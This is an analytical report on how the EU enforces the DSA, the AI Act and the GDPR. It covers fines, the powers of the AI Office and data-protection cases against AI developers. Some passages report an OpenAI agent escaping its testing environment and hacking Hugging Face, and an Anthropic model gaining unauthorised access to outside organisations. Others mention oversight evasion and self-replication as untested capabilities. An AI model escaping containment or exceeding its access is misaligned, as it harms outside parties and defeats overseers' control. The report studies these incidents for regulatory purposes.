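On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, and another 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously, which are abilities central to the risk of losing control.

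The finding is good evidence that a company cannot meet the Code with high scores on general benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about the tests that companies run for dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic had used, as well as coding tests, which are relevant to a model's cyberattack skills. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor way to find out whether a model will evade oversight. Testers need to give the model a task and watch what it does, and the Code already calls for task-based tests and simulations.

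MMLU's own test has about 14,000 questions, but the study counts 115,700, apparently because it includes training questions distributed with the test. This makes the sample seem more impressive than it is, but it does not affect the main result, because none of the benchmarks tested the missing capabilities.

### How well does the Code fit AI agents?

AI agents often have access to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on three assumptions that hold less well for agents: that a developer can define the limits of a system when it is released, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the law can divide responsibility clearly between the companies involved.

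In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. These losses are far too small to count as systemic risk, but they show that a good result in one setting may be weak evidence of how a model will perform in another.

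Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains little about the malicious misuse of agents, while the Code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. They are more critical of how the Act handles privacy, fairness and human oversight. For example, an agent that moves between someone's work email and private calendar may reveal information from one in the other, and a person cannot easily supervise a system designed to work without supervision.

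The Code deals with some features of agents directly. Companies must test a model with the kinds of tools they expect it to have in use. If the model later gains new tools that materially change what it can do, they may have to update their report. The Code also lists collusion and conflict between AI systems as sources of risk. This partly answers the complaint by Hacker and colleagues that EU law overlooks interactions between agents.

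Under the Code, each provider assesses its own model, so providers can miss risks that arise when their models interact. Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on one provider's model, an airline builds a pricing agent on another's, and the two agents set off a run of false bookings. Even if each provider had tested its own model properly, neither could have tested the combination without knowing what the other companies had built. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen this information gap between model providers, system providers and deployers. The Code encourages providers to cooperate with the companies that use their models, but those companies may not have signed it.

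## How does the Commission enforce these duties, and what has it done so far?

The European Commission fined three companies under the DSA between December 2025 and July 2026. X had to pay €120 million for a misleading design and for breaching transparency duties. Temu had to pay €200 million and AliExpress €550 million, both for breaching systemic-risk duties. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent them requests for information, but no fine or forced withdrawal had become public.

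### How a DSA case proceeds

A case usually begins with a request for information. The Commission can send a simple request or adopt a formal decision that obliges the company to answer. A false answer to either can lead to a fine of up to 1% of the company's annual turnover. The Commission can also interview staff, inspect premises and order a company to preserve documents. It ordered TikTok to preserve documents during the Romanian election in December 2024.

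Many requests have no visible result. YouTube had received five by early November 2026 without facing formal proceedings, according to the European Commission's list of its enforcement steps. By then the Commission had opened proceedings against 12 of the 28 designated services, none of them run by Google, Amazon or Apple.

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it suspects a breach. This step does not establish that the company broke the law, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

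If the evidence supports the suspicion, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings. The company can then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes this stage in a case about scam advertisements.

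A company can offer commitments to settle the case. If the Commission accepts them, they become legally binding, and the Commission closes that part of the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. If the company later breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it for the breach and reopen the case.

Otherwise the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The amount depends on the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach.

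The company must also fix the problem. If it has breached one of the extra duties for the largest services, it must submit an action plan under Article 75. The Board has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is good enough. If the company still does not comply, the Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

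The company can challenge the decision in the General Court, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission cannot block a service itself. In extreme cases, it can ask the national coordinator to seek a temporary block from a national court.

### What the national coordinators do

Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains that Article 56(2) of the DSA gives only the Commission the power to enforce the largest services' extra duties, including assessing systemic risk and giving researchers access to data.

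The coordinator in the country where a very large platform's company is established can still enforce the platform's ordinary duties, such as avoiding deceptive design and protecting minors, unless the Commission has opened proceedings over the same breach.

Coordinators also help with cases they cannot decide. In the Meta case, the Commission used complaints it had received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators. Users can complain to the authority in their own country, which may notice a local scam long before the Commission does. The coordinators also vote on the Board's opinions, which the Commission does not have to follow.

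### The supervisory fee

The DSA makes the companies pay for their own supervision. Each year the Commission estimates its costs and divides them among the designated services, mainly by number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. A company with a profit of €10 billion therefore pays at most €5 million, and a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta objected that this leaves profitable companies to pay for the others.

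Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in the General Court. To divide the costs, the Commission needed comparable user numbers, so it devised a method for estimating them. It explained this method in the individual decisions setting each company's fee.

On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled those decisions in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* and *TikTok Technology v Commission*, because the method was an essential part of the fee and the DSA requires the Commission to set it in a delegated act. The choice of instrument matters because Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but not an individual fee decision.

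The rulings left the fee in place and did not require immediate refunds. The Court kept the effects of the annulled decisions for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly. The AI Act has no comparable fee for model providers, so the AI Office depends more on the EU's general budget.

### The first fine: X

The Commission adopted its first non-compliance decision on 5 December 2025, almost two years after it opened proceedings against X. eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* describes three breaches:

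- X's blue checkmark was deceptive. On Twitter it had once shown that the company had checked who ran an account, but X sold it to paying users.
- The advertising archive did not meet the disclosure rules in Article 39.
- X obstructed researchers who wanted public data, which Article 40(12) entitles them to use for studying systemic risks.

The decision did not concern X's systemic-risk assessment, but researchers and the public need the archive and the data to check whether such an assessment is accurate.

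X had 60 working days to explain how it would end the deceptive use of the checkmark, and 90 to submit an action plan on the archive and researchers' access. It promised better search tools for the archive, faster screening of researchers and free access to public data. It also agreed to stop forbidding eligible researchers from scraping public data (collecting it with software).

On 15 June 2026 the Board found the changes only partially adequate and the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of the proposed audit. The European Commission accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit, which will be the first real test of the plan.

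X's companies and Elon Musk filed three challenges in February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. X.AI Holdings, one of the companies the Commission held liable, raised eight grounds, which are summarised in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). The company argues, for example, that the Commission read Articles 39 and 40(12) too broadly, withheld evidence and ignored how new the alleged breaches were when it set the fine.

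The argument over who counts as the "provider" of X has the widest consequences. The Commission treated Musk and several companies as a single economic entity, a concept from competition law, and X.AI Holdings argues that the DSA does not allow this. If the Court agrees, the Commission may have to calculate the 6% limit from the turnover of a smaller group, which could sharply lower the maximum fine for platforms that belong to large corporate groups.

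### Other cases on transparency and users' rights

In the other main cases of this kind, companies have offered commitments or the Commission has not yet decided. The table shows where the cases stood in early December 2026.

| Service | Provision and subject | Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Articles 25, 39 and 40(12): checkmark, advertising archive, researchers' access | Decision, December 2025 | €120 million fine; action plan accepted in July 2026; court challenges |
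| AliExpress | Several, including Articles 30 and 39: identifying traders, advertising, recommender systems | Commitments, June 2025 | Binding; no fine on these points |
| TikTok | Article 39: advertising archive | Commitments, December 2025 | Binding; no fine |
| Facebook and Instagram | Articles 16 and 20: reporting illegal content and challenging moderation | Commitments, November 2026 | Binding; four months to carry them out |
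| Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | Article 40(12): researchers' access | Preliminary findings, October 2025 | No final decision announced |

Meta's commitments show why the Commission might prefer a settlement to a fine. Meta has four months to make it easier for users to report illegal content and contest moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. A fine would probably have led to a court case, which might have delayed these changes.

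But a settlement's terms can be weak. According to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, the Commission found that AliExpress's 2025 commitments lacked specific, measurable targets and outside verification, a year after they were made. AliExpress is partly to blame, but the Commission had approved the commitments and made them binding.

### Cases on systemic-risk assessment and mitigation

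The Commission first secured a result under Articles 34 and 35 in August 2024, when TikTok promised to withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards from the EU permanently. That case took 105 days, much less time than the cases that led to fines.

| Service | Provision and subject | Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | Articles 34 and 35: programme that rewarded users for watching videos | Commitments, August 2024 | TikTok withdrew the programme |
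| Temu | Article 34: assessment of illegal products | Decision, May 2026 | €200 million fine; action plan accepted in October 2026 |
| Temu | Article 35: measures against illegal products | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | Open |
| AliExpress | Articles 34 and 35: illegal products | Decision, July 2026 | €550 million fine; action plan due in October 2026 |
| TikTok | Articles 34 and 35: addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 | Open |
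| TikTok | Articles 34 and 35: "rabbit holes" | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | Open |
| Pornhub, Stripchat and XNXX | Articles 28, 34 and 35: protection of minors | Preliminary findings, March 2026 | Open |
| Facebook and Instagram | Articles 34 and 35: scam advertisements | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | Open |
| X | Articles 34 and 35: illegal content, Grok and recommender systems | Proceedings since December 2023, extended in January 2026 | Open |

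The table omits some preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta. The Commission also opened proceedings in 2026 against Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com. The Shein case concerns illegal products, addictive design and the transparency of its recommender system.

The Commission's fine against **Temu** was the first for a poor systemic-risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu had also failed to examine how its recommender system and paid influencers could spread illegal products.

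The Commission checked Temu's assessment by having an independent organisation buy and test products. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. Customs and product-safety authorities also reported high rates of illegal products in the categories they had tested. The announcement omits the percentages and how the testers chose the products, so the tests are a poor guide to how common such goods are on Temu as a whole. They are still strong evidence against Temu's assessment, which rated the danger as low without any product testing.

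The decision clarifies what "diligently" means in Article 34. A company must use evidence about its own service and consider how that service's design could increase the risk. A well-organised document that only repeats what is true of the whole industry is not enough. This is a stricter test than most auditors had applied.

The Commission dealt with Temu's safeguards separately. In November 2026 it provisionally found that Temu's product checks, content moderation and penalties were ineffective, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*. Temu could therefore face a second fine, even though the Commission has accepted the company's plan for better assessments.

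AliExpress's €550 million fine covers failures in both assessing and mitigating risks. According to Jahangir, the company had not properly checked whether it had enough resources to look for illegal products, and it had overstated how well its systems detected and removed them. Investigators found counterfeit goods, unsafe toys and potentially dangerous cosmetics that were still available after someone had flagged them.

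AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it had invested substantially in product safety. It plans to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*). The Commission took the early stage of DSA enforcement into account when it set the amount, so later offenders could pay more for a similar breach.

The European Commission's preliminary findings of November 2026 on TikTok concern its "For You" feed. The more a user watches one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls this a "rabbit hole" and considers vulnerable adults and minors especially at risk (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

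European officials described the TikTok case as their first direct challenge to a large social network's engagement-based recommender system (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments, but in the Commission's view it neither analysed them properly nor introduced adequate safeguards. The case will be harder to prove than Temu's, because a laboratory can show that a charger is unsafe, but separating a feed's effect on someone's mood from their reasons for watching sad videos is much more difficult.

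**Meta.** In the case about scam advertisements, the Commission used Meta's own reports as evidence. Meta had identified the risk, but its first four annual assessments of Facebook and Instagram showed little change in it. Meanwhile, millions of deceptive advertisements appeared billions of times. Some used AI-generated images of public figures to promote false investments.

The Commission suggests that Meta verify who its advertisers are, train its reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks. A platform therefore takes a legal risk if it reports the same problem every year without improving its response. Companies may react by describing their risks more vaguely, although the Temu decision makes that risky too.

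None of the three fines concerns elections or public debate. The Commission has had the most success under Articles 34 and 35 with harms that other laws already define, such as the sale of unsafe toys.

### What the AI Office can do to model providers

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three main powers of the AI Office, each more intrusive than the last.

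1. **Documents.** Under Article 91, the office can demand technical documentation, model reports and other information.
2. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, it can test a model if the documents are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an interface or to the source code.
3. **Measures.** Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

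Suppose a provider reports that its model gives only slight help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The AI Office doubts this and asks for the full test results. The results show that the testers stopped as soon as the model refused to answer, so the office has experts test a version without those refusals. If the experts find a serious danger, the Commission can require the provider to improve its safeguards and, if nothing else works, to withdraw the model.

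Before several enforcement steps, the office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action, much as it does under the DSA.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €300 million could therefore have to pay €15 million, although 3% of its turnover is €9 million. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. The lower maximum appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets the same maximum for these failures as for other breaches. The lower figures resemble those in Article 99 for misleading national authorities.

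The power to withdraw a model is more drastic than anything the Commission can do on its own under the DSA. But it would have little effect on copies of an open-source model that people have already downloaded.

The AI Office has set up a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with a provider to report possible breaches, and companies that build on a model can also report its provider, according to the European Commission. These reports could be especially valuable because providers publish little about their risk assessments. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office.

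### Who supervises AI systems after the AI Omnibus?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026, expanded the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems. The original AI Act gave the office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems that providers built on their own general-purpose models, but not over systems built on another company's model, even within a very large platform.

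| Example | Supervisor before the Omnibus | Supervisor now |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office had powers, but national authorities had a role too | AI Office |
| A chatbot within a very large platform, built on another company's model | National authority | AI Office |
| A bank's loan software, built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
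| An AI system used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The first row has exceptions. For instance, national authorities still supervise AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

The change reduces the risk that authorities in different countries will reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. It also lets one office examine both a model and the product built on it. For now, the office mainly checks whether these systems comply with the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules, such as the duty to label deepfakes. Its workload will grow when the rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

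### First steps under the AI Act

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues", describes them as its "first tool of choice", and says they continue alongside its new powers. The office may use those powers when talks do not resolve its concerns, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication.

The Commission soon used the first of these powers, sending providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, infers that the AI Office expects these providers to have their documentation ready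 and to have either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

Two incidents that summer brought more pressure. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to get "their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

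The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development. These provisions are consistent if the Article 55 duty covers only further development of a model already on the market. That reading would leave out accidents with a model that nobody outside the company can use yet, even though these can harm outsiders just as much.

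Before the powers took effect, Christoph asked whether the office would check providers routinely or wait for something to go wrong. It has now done both, but it has not yet shown whether it will order an independent evaluation when a company's answers are unsatisfactory.

### Why has enforcement been slow?

The Commission took 19 months from opening proceedings to fining Temu, almost 24 for X and 28 for AliExpress. It needed more than 30 months just to reach preliminary findings on TikTok's rabbit holes and Meta's scam advertisements. The part of the X case about illegal content was still open after almost three years.

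Staffing is the most common reason given for doubts about the AI Act. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026. These 36 people and the 40 safety staff probably overlap.

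Those few dozen people have to supervise some of the richest companies in the world. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph also thinks too few independent experts can evaluate the most advanced models. The Commission's DSA team began with more staff and with experience from competition law, so understaffing explains less of the delay in enforcing the DSA.

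The procedure also takes time. The Commission must give companies access to its file, consider their replies and consult the Board. If it doesn't follow these steps properly, it may lose in court. X.AI Holdings already argues that the Commission withheld evidence and denied it full access to the file. These safeguards justify a gap between preliminary findings and a decision, but they do not explain why the preliminary findings took so long.

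That earlier delay has more to do with evidence and the novelty of the law. When the Commission opened its first cases, no decision had established what a diligent assessment looks like. It also had to gather its own evidence, for instance by testing products or studying internal documents. Cases move faster when the company can easily remove the problem. TikTok could end its rewards programme, but withdrawing its main feed would change the whole service.

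Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation matters most in a given case. Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, told the European Parliament that the Commission treats open investigations as a priority but cannot comment on their confidential findings. Political caution could cause the same delays, and outsiders cannot rule it out from the published dates alone.

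## How far can the GDPR deal with risks to society as a whole?

The GDPR contains no duties about systemic risk, but national authorities can use it against some of the harms that the DSA and the AI Act address, and they can act quickly. Ten days after a ChatGPT data leak in March 2023, Italy's authority banned OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy. The GDPR is most useful when the harm comes from how a company handles personal data. It is much less useful when the harm falls on something people share, such as a fair election, and it does not apply if no personal data are involved.

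### What makes the GDPR powerful?

The GDPR is nicknamed the "law of everything" because so much information counts as personal data, according to the handbook chapter *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025). Even information that isn't private counts if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. In the *Breyer* case, the Court of Justice held that a visitor's temporary IP address was personal data even for a website that did not know who the visitor was, because the website had a legal way to get the missing details from the internet provider, for instance after a cyberattack. On this test, viewing histories are almost always personal data, and so is much of the text that AI developers collect from the web.

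Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to use personal data fairly. *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* (Yang and Yan, 2026) interprets this as a duty to balance the company's interests against those of the people whose data it uses. On this reading, a data protection authority could object to a video feed that uses signs of a teenager's low mood to keep them watching, even if the platform's privacy notice mentions the practice.

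Under Article 25, a controller must build data protection into a system from the planning stage. It must also carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. These rights go well beyond privacy. Yang and Yan point out that the GDPR's recitals mention freedom of thought and expression, and list discrimination among the harms that misuse of data can cause.

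Article 80 helps when a practice harms many people slightly. They can ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and a country can let such organisations act without being asked. In a 2022 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice allowed a German consumer association to sue without identifying any particular victim.

A data protection authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and can ban it from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. For a chatbot or a personalised feed, such a ban comes close to a ban on the service. The Commission cannot impose such a ban on its own under the DSA.

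### The Italian case against ChatGPT

When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so each national authority could act for people in its own country. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. On 30 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, imposed a ban, and OpenAI suspended access in Italy.

The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, and ordered several measures, including a media campaign to tell Italians how ChatGPT uses personal data. The service was back by 28 April, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). In less than a month, one national authority had made a major AI company change how it treated its users.

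The fine took much longer. In November 2024 the Garante found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the March 2023 leak;
- not identified a legal ground for training its models on personal data before it started;
- given people inadequate information about the use of their data;
- had no system for checking users' ages;
- not carried out the media campaign.

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month public information campaign. The finding on age checks relied partly on Article 25, which shows that an authority can use a rule about the design of data processing to protect children. But none of the findings concerned the effect of ChatGPT's answers on public debate.

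OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled it on 18 March 2026 after examining only the first, which was that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case.

On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU. This made the Irish authority the lead authority under the one-stop-shop. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante made its decision almost nine months after the change, too late to keep the case.

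The Garante argued that this rule covers only continuing breaches, and it had sent the parts of the case about those breaches to Ireland. The court disagreed. The EDPB had written that the issue arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, which does not exclude finished ones. The Garante's approach would also force a court to examine whether a breach had ended before deciding who could investigate it.

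The legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* criticises this reasoning because Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If so, the judgment took the case away from Italy and left no authority able to pursue it. The commentary mentions the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all those cases by opening an office before the first decision. This is a serious gap if the commentary is right about Ireland's powers, but that is unsettled, and the Rome court assumed that the case could continue in Dublin.

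PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* notes that the ruling does not decide whether OpenAI had a valid legal ground for training. That question matters most to other AI developers, and no court in the case has ruled on it more than three years after the ban. The online entry for the fine, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), now contains only a notice that the authority has temporarily removed the decision.

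The day after the judgment, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up the enforcement record in its title as one fine and "zero survivors". The Garante has since fined the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI only €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

Urgent national measures, which worked best in the Italian case, are still possible under Article 66. Any authority concerned can take them in its own country for up to three months, even if another authority leads the case. Lasting cross-border measures depend on the lead authority, and such cases are often slow.

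### What the EDPB decided about AI models

In September 2024 national authorities had no common position on AI models, so the Irish authority asked the EDPB for one. The EDPB responded in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which gives authorities a framework for examining models but does not assess any particular one.

The first issue is whether a finished model still contains personal data. A model stores numbers, not documents, but it can sometimes reproduce facts about people from its training data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract such data from the model or get it through queries, even by accident. The developer needs evidence for this, and authorities have to decide case by case.

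The second issue is the legal ground for training. Most people whose data developers collect from the web have never agreed to it, so developers often rely on "legitimate interests". This ground requires three steps:

1. The developer must have a lawful, clearly defined and real interest, such as building a chatbot that helps users.
2. It must need the personal data. If a model without personal data would achieve the same purpose, this step fails.
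3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

In the third step, the EDPB considers harms beyond privacy. Mass collection of online data may make people feel watched and discourage them from speaking freely. A model may also recommend harmful content to vulnerable people or discriminate between job applicants. Some of these effects resemble the categories in Article 34 of the DSA. Self-censorship is especially close to a harm to society, because public debate suffers if many people become more cautious.

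The third issue is what happens if the developer trained the model illegally. An authority can order the developer to erase part of the training data or, if this is proportionate, the whole dataset and the model. A different company that uses the model must check appropriately whether the developer broke the law, for instance by finding out whether a regulator or court has ruled against the developer. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it without personal data, and the illegal training does not make that use illegal.

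The power to have a model erased resembles the Commission's power to recall one under the AI Act, but the grounds for using it differ. An authority could order the erasure of a fairly harmless model because of how the developer obtained the data, but not of a dangerous model whose developer had followed the GDPR.

### Why do model developers escape some duties?

A company that trains a model on personal data is the controller for that training. If it also offers a chatbot, it is usually the controller for users' conversations as well. But it does not become a controller just by making a model that others use.

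Suppose a hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own computers to summarise patients' records. The developer never receives the records. The hospital decides why and how to use them, so it is the controller and must carry out any DPIA, although it may know little about how the developer built or tested the model. Article 25 does not bind the developer in this case. Recital 78 states only that producers "should be encouraged" to consider data protection when they design products (ISW Legal, *GDPR Recitals*).

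The GDPR relies on customers to demand suitable products from their suppliers. A hospital can refuse to buy a model that leaks data, but it has little influence over a developer with millions of other customers. The AI Act fills part of this gap by giving the developer its own duties towards the companies that build on its model.

The Court of Justice has widened the GDPR's reach through joint control, where two organisations together decide why and how to process data. It found that Facebook shared control with people who ran fan pages on its site and with an online clothing shop that had added Facebook's "Like" button. In each case, however, both sides took part in a particular use of personal data, whereas the developer in the hospital example does not.

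### A video feed before an election

Suppose a very large video platform ranks videos by how long it expects each user to watch. In the month before an election, the feed begins to favour one party because that party's videos hold people's attention. Ten million voters each see two more of the party's videos than they otherwise would. This hardly interferes with any one person's rights. But if the extra videos win over one in 500 of these voters, the party gains 20,000 votes, which could decide a close election.

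The platform would almost certainly need a DPIA, because it profiles millions of people and their viewing may reveal political opinions, which the GDPR treats as sensitive. The GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires the DPIA before the processing starts. Article 35(7), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, requires it to cover the necessity of the processing, the risks to people and the safeguards. The platform must also assess its systemic risks every year under the DSA.

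| What each law asks | DPIA under Article 35 GDPR | Systemic-risk assessment under Article 34 DSA |
|---|---|---|
| When must the platform do it? | Before the profiling starts, with a review if the risk changes | Every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact |
| What must it examine? | How the feed uses personal data, and for what purpose | The design, functioning and use of the whole service |
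| Does the feed need this profiling? | The platform must assess whether it is necessary and proportionate | No separate question |
| Who or what might suffer harm? | Individuals, through their rights and freedoms | Individuals, and also elections and civic discourse |
| Could fake accounts manipulate the feed? | Relevant if this creates a risk to the people whose data the platform uses | The platform must consider it |
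| Do risks differ between regions or languages? | No express question | The platform must consider it |
| What must it do about the risks? | Set out safeguards for people's data and rights | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing the feed |
| Who checks the result? | The authority can demand the DPIA, and the platform must consult it if a high risk remains | An outside auditor, the Commission and the national coordinator |
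| What does the public see? | Nothing, unless the platform chooses to publish the DPIA | A version without confidential information |

In a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, a platform must consider whether it needs to guess users' political interests to run its feed. The Digital Services Act does not require this. If the feed can run without those guesses, the GDPR gives the platform a strong reason to stop making them. This could reduce the risk of manipulation more than labelling a misleading video would.

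But less profiling would not always solve the problem. The platform might show the party's videos to everyone equally often, without using anyone's profile. The election could be just as distorted, and a DPIA on profiling would probably not cover that risk.

A careful company could still take a broad view of its DPIA. Article 35(1) refers to the rights of "natural persons", which includes people who do not use the platform, so the company could treat a distorted feed as a threat to each voter's freedom to form an opinion. That reading is reasonable, but Article 35(7) requires an assessment of the risks to "data subjects", the people whose data the company processes, and mentions "other persons concerned" only in connection with safeguards. Neither phrase covers the fairness of the election as such. A company could therefore complete a thorough DPIA without calculating how much extra attention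 the party received across the country.

This omission is harder to discover because the GDPR does not require companies to publish DPIAs or have them audited. Researchers can at least read the published DSA assessments, though they have found them difficult to compare. The duty to consult the authority also depends on the company's own view of the risk that remains after its safeguards. If the company rates this risk as low, the authority may never see the DPIA unless it asks.

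### A dangerous model trained without personal data

Suppose a developer trains a model on chemical reactions, measurements from laboratory equipment, and protein structures from bacteria and viruses. The data include no names, patient records or human genes. Tests suggest that the model could help someone make a virus more infectious.

The GDPR does not apply to training an AI model on data that do not relate to identifiable people. The finished model contains no personal data either. The developer needs no legal ground or DPIA for the training, and no data protection authority can order it to delete the model. The EDPB's Opinion covers only models trained with personal data, so it gives authorities no guidance on such a model.

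If the developer offers the model online, it will probably store customers' names, payment details and questions. The GDPR applies to those records, and an authority could punish the developer for keeping them too long or securing them badly. But correcting these faults would not make the model less dangerous. If people download the model instead, the developer may not have such records.

The GDPR could apply to a chatbot with the same abilities, because developers train chatbots on text from the web, which includes personal data. An authority might even try to consider the danger when it balances the developer's interests against people's rights. The EDPB mentions malicious use of AI among the risks to people's safety, and the web contains data about so many people that those at risk from a virus would largely be the people whose data is on it.

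However, this would strain the law. The balancing test concerns how processing people's data affects those people, and a person's old forum posts have little to do with a model's capabilities in virology. Protection against biological weapons would also depend on whether the developer happened to use personal data.

The AI Act might not cover the model trained on scientific data either. Like the protein-design model ESM3, it may be too specialised to count as general-purpose.

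### Does data protection already cover collective harm?

Scholars disagree about whether data protection mainly gives rights to individuals or regulates a kind of infrastructure that everyone depends on. The answer affects how broadly authorities should interpret terms such as "fairness" and "risk".

The GDPR's wording favours the individual view, because its stated aim and the rights it grants both concern individual people. *AI Meets the GDPR* likewise describes the law as protecting the fundamental rights of people whose data is processed by organisations. One advantage of this approach is that a person can defend their rights in court even if the regulator has other priorities or most people benefit from the breach.

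Yang and Yan defend the infrastructure view. They argue that privacy law keeps others out of a person's private life, whereas data protection law sets the conditions under which data can circulate. They compare data protection law to traffic law, which does not ban driving but requires licences, vehicle checks and accident reports. In the GDPR, DPIAs, records of processing and duties to report leaks play a similar role.

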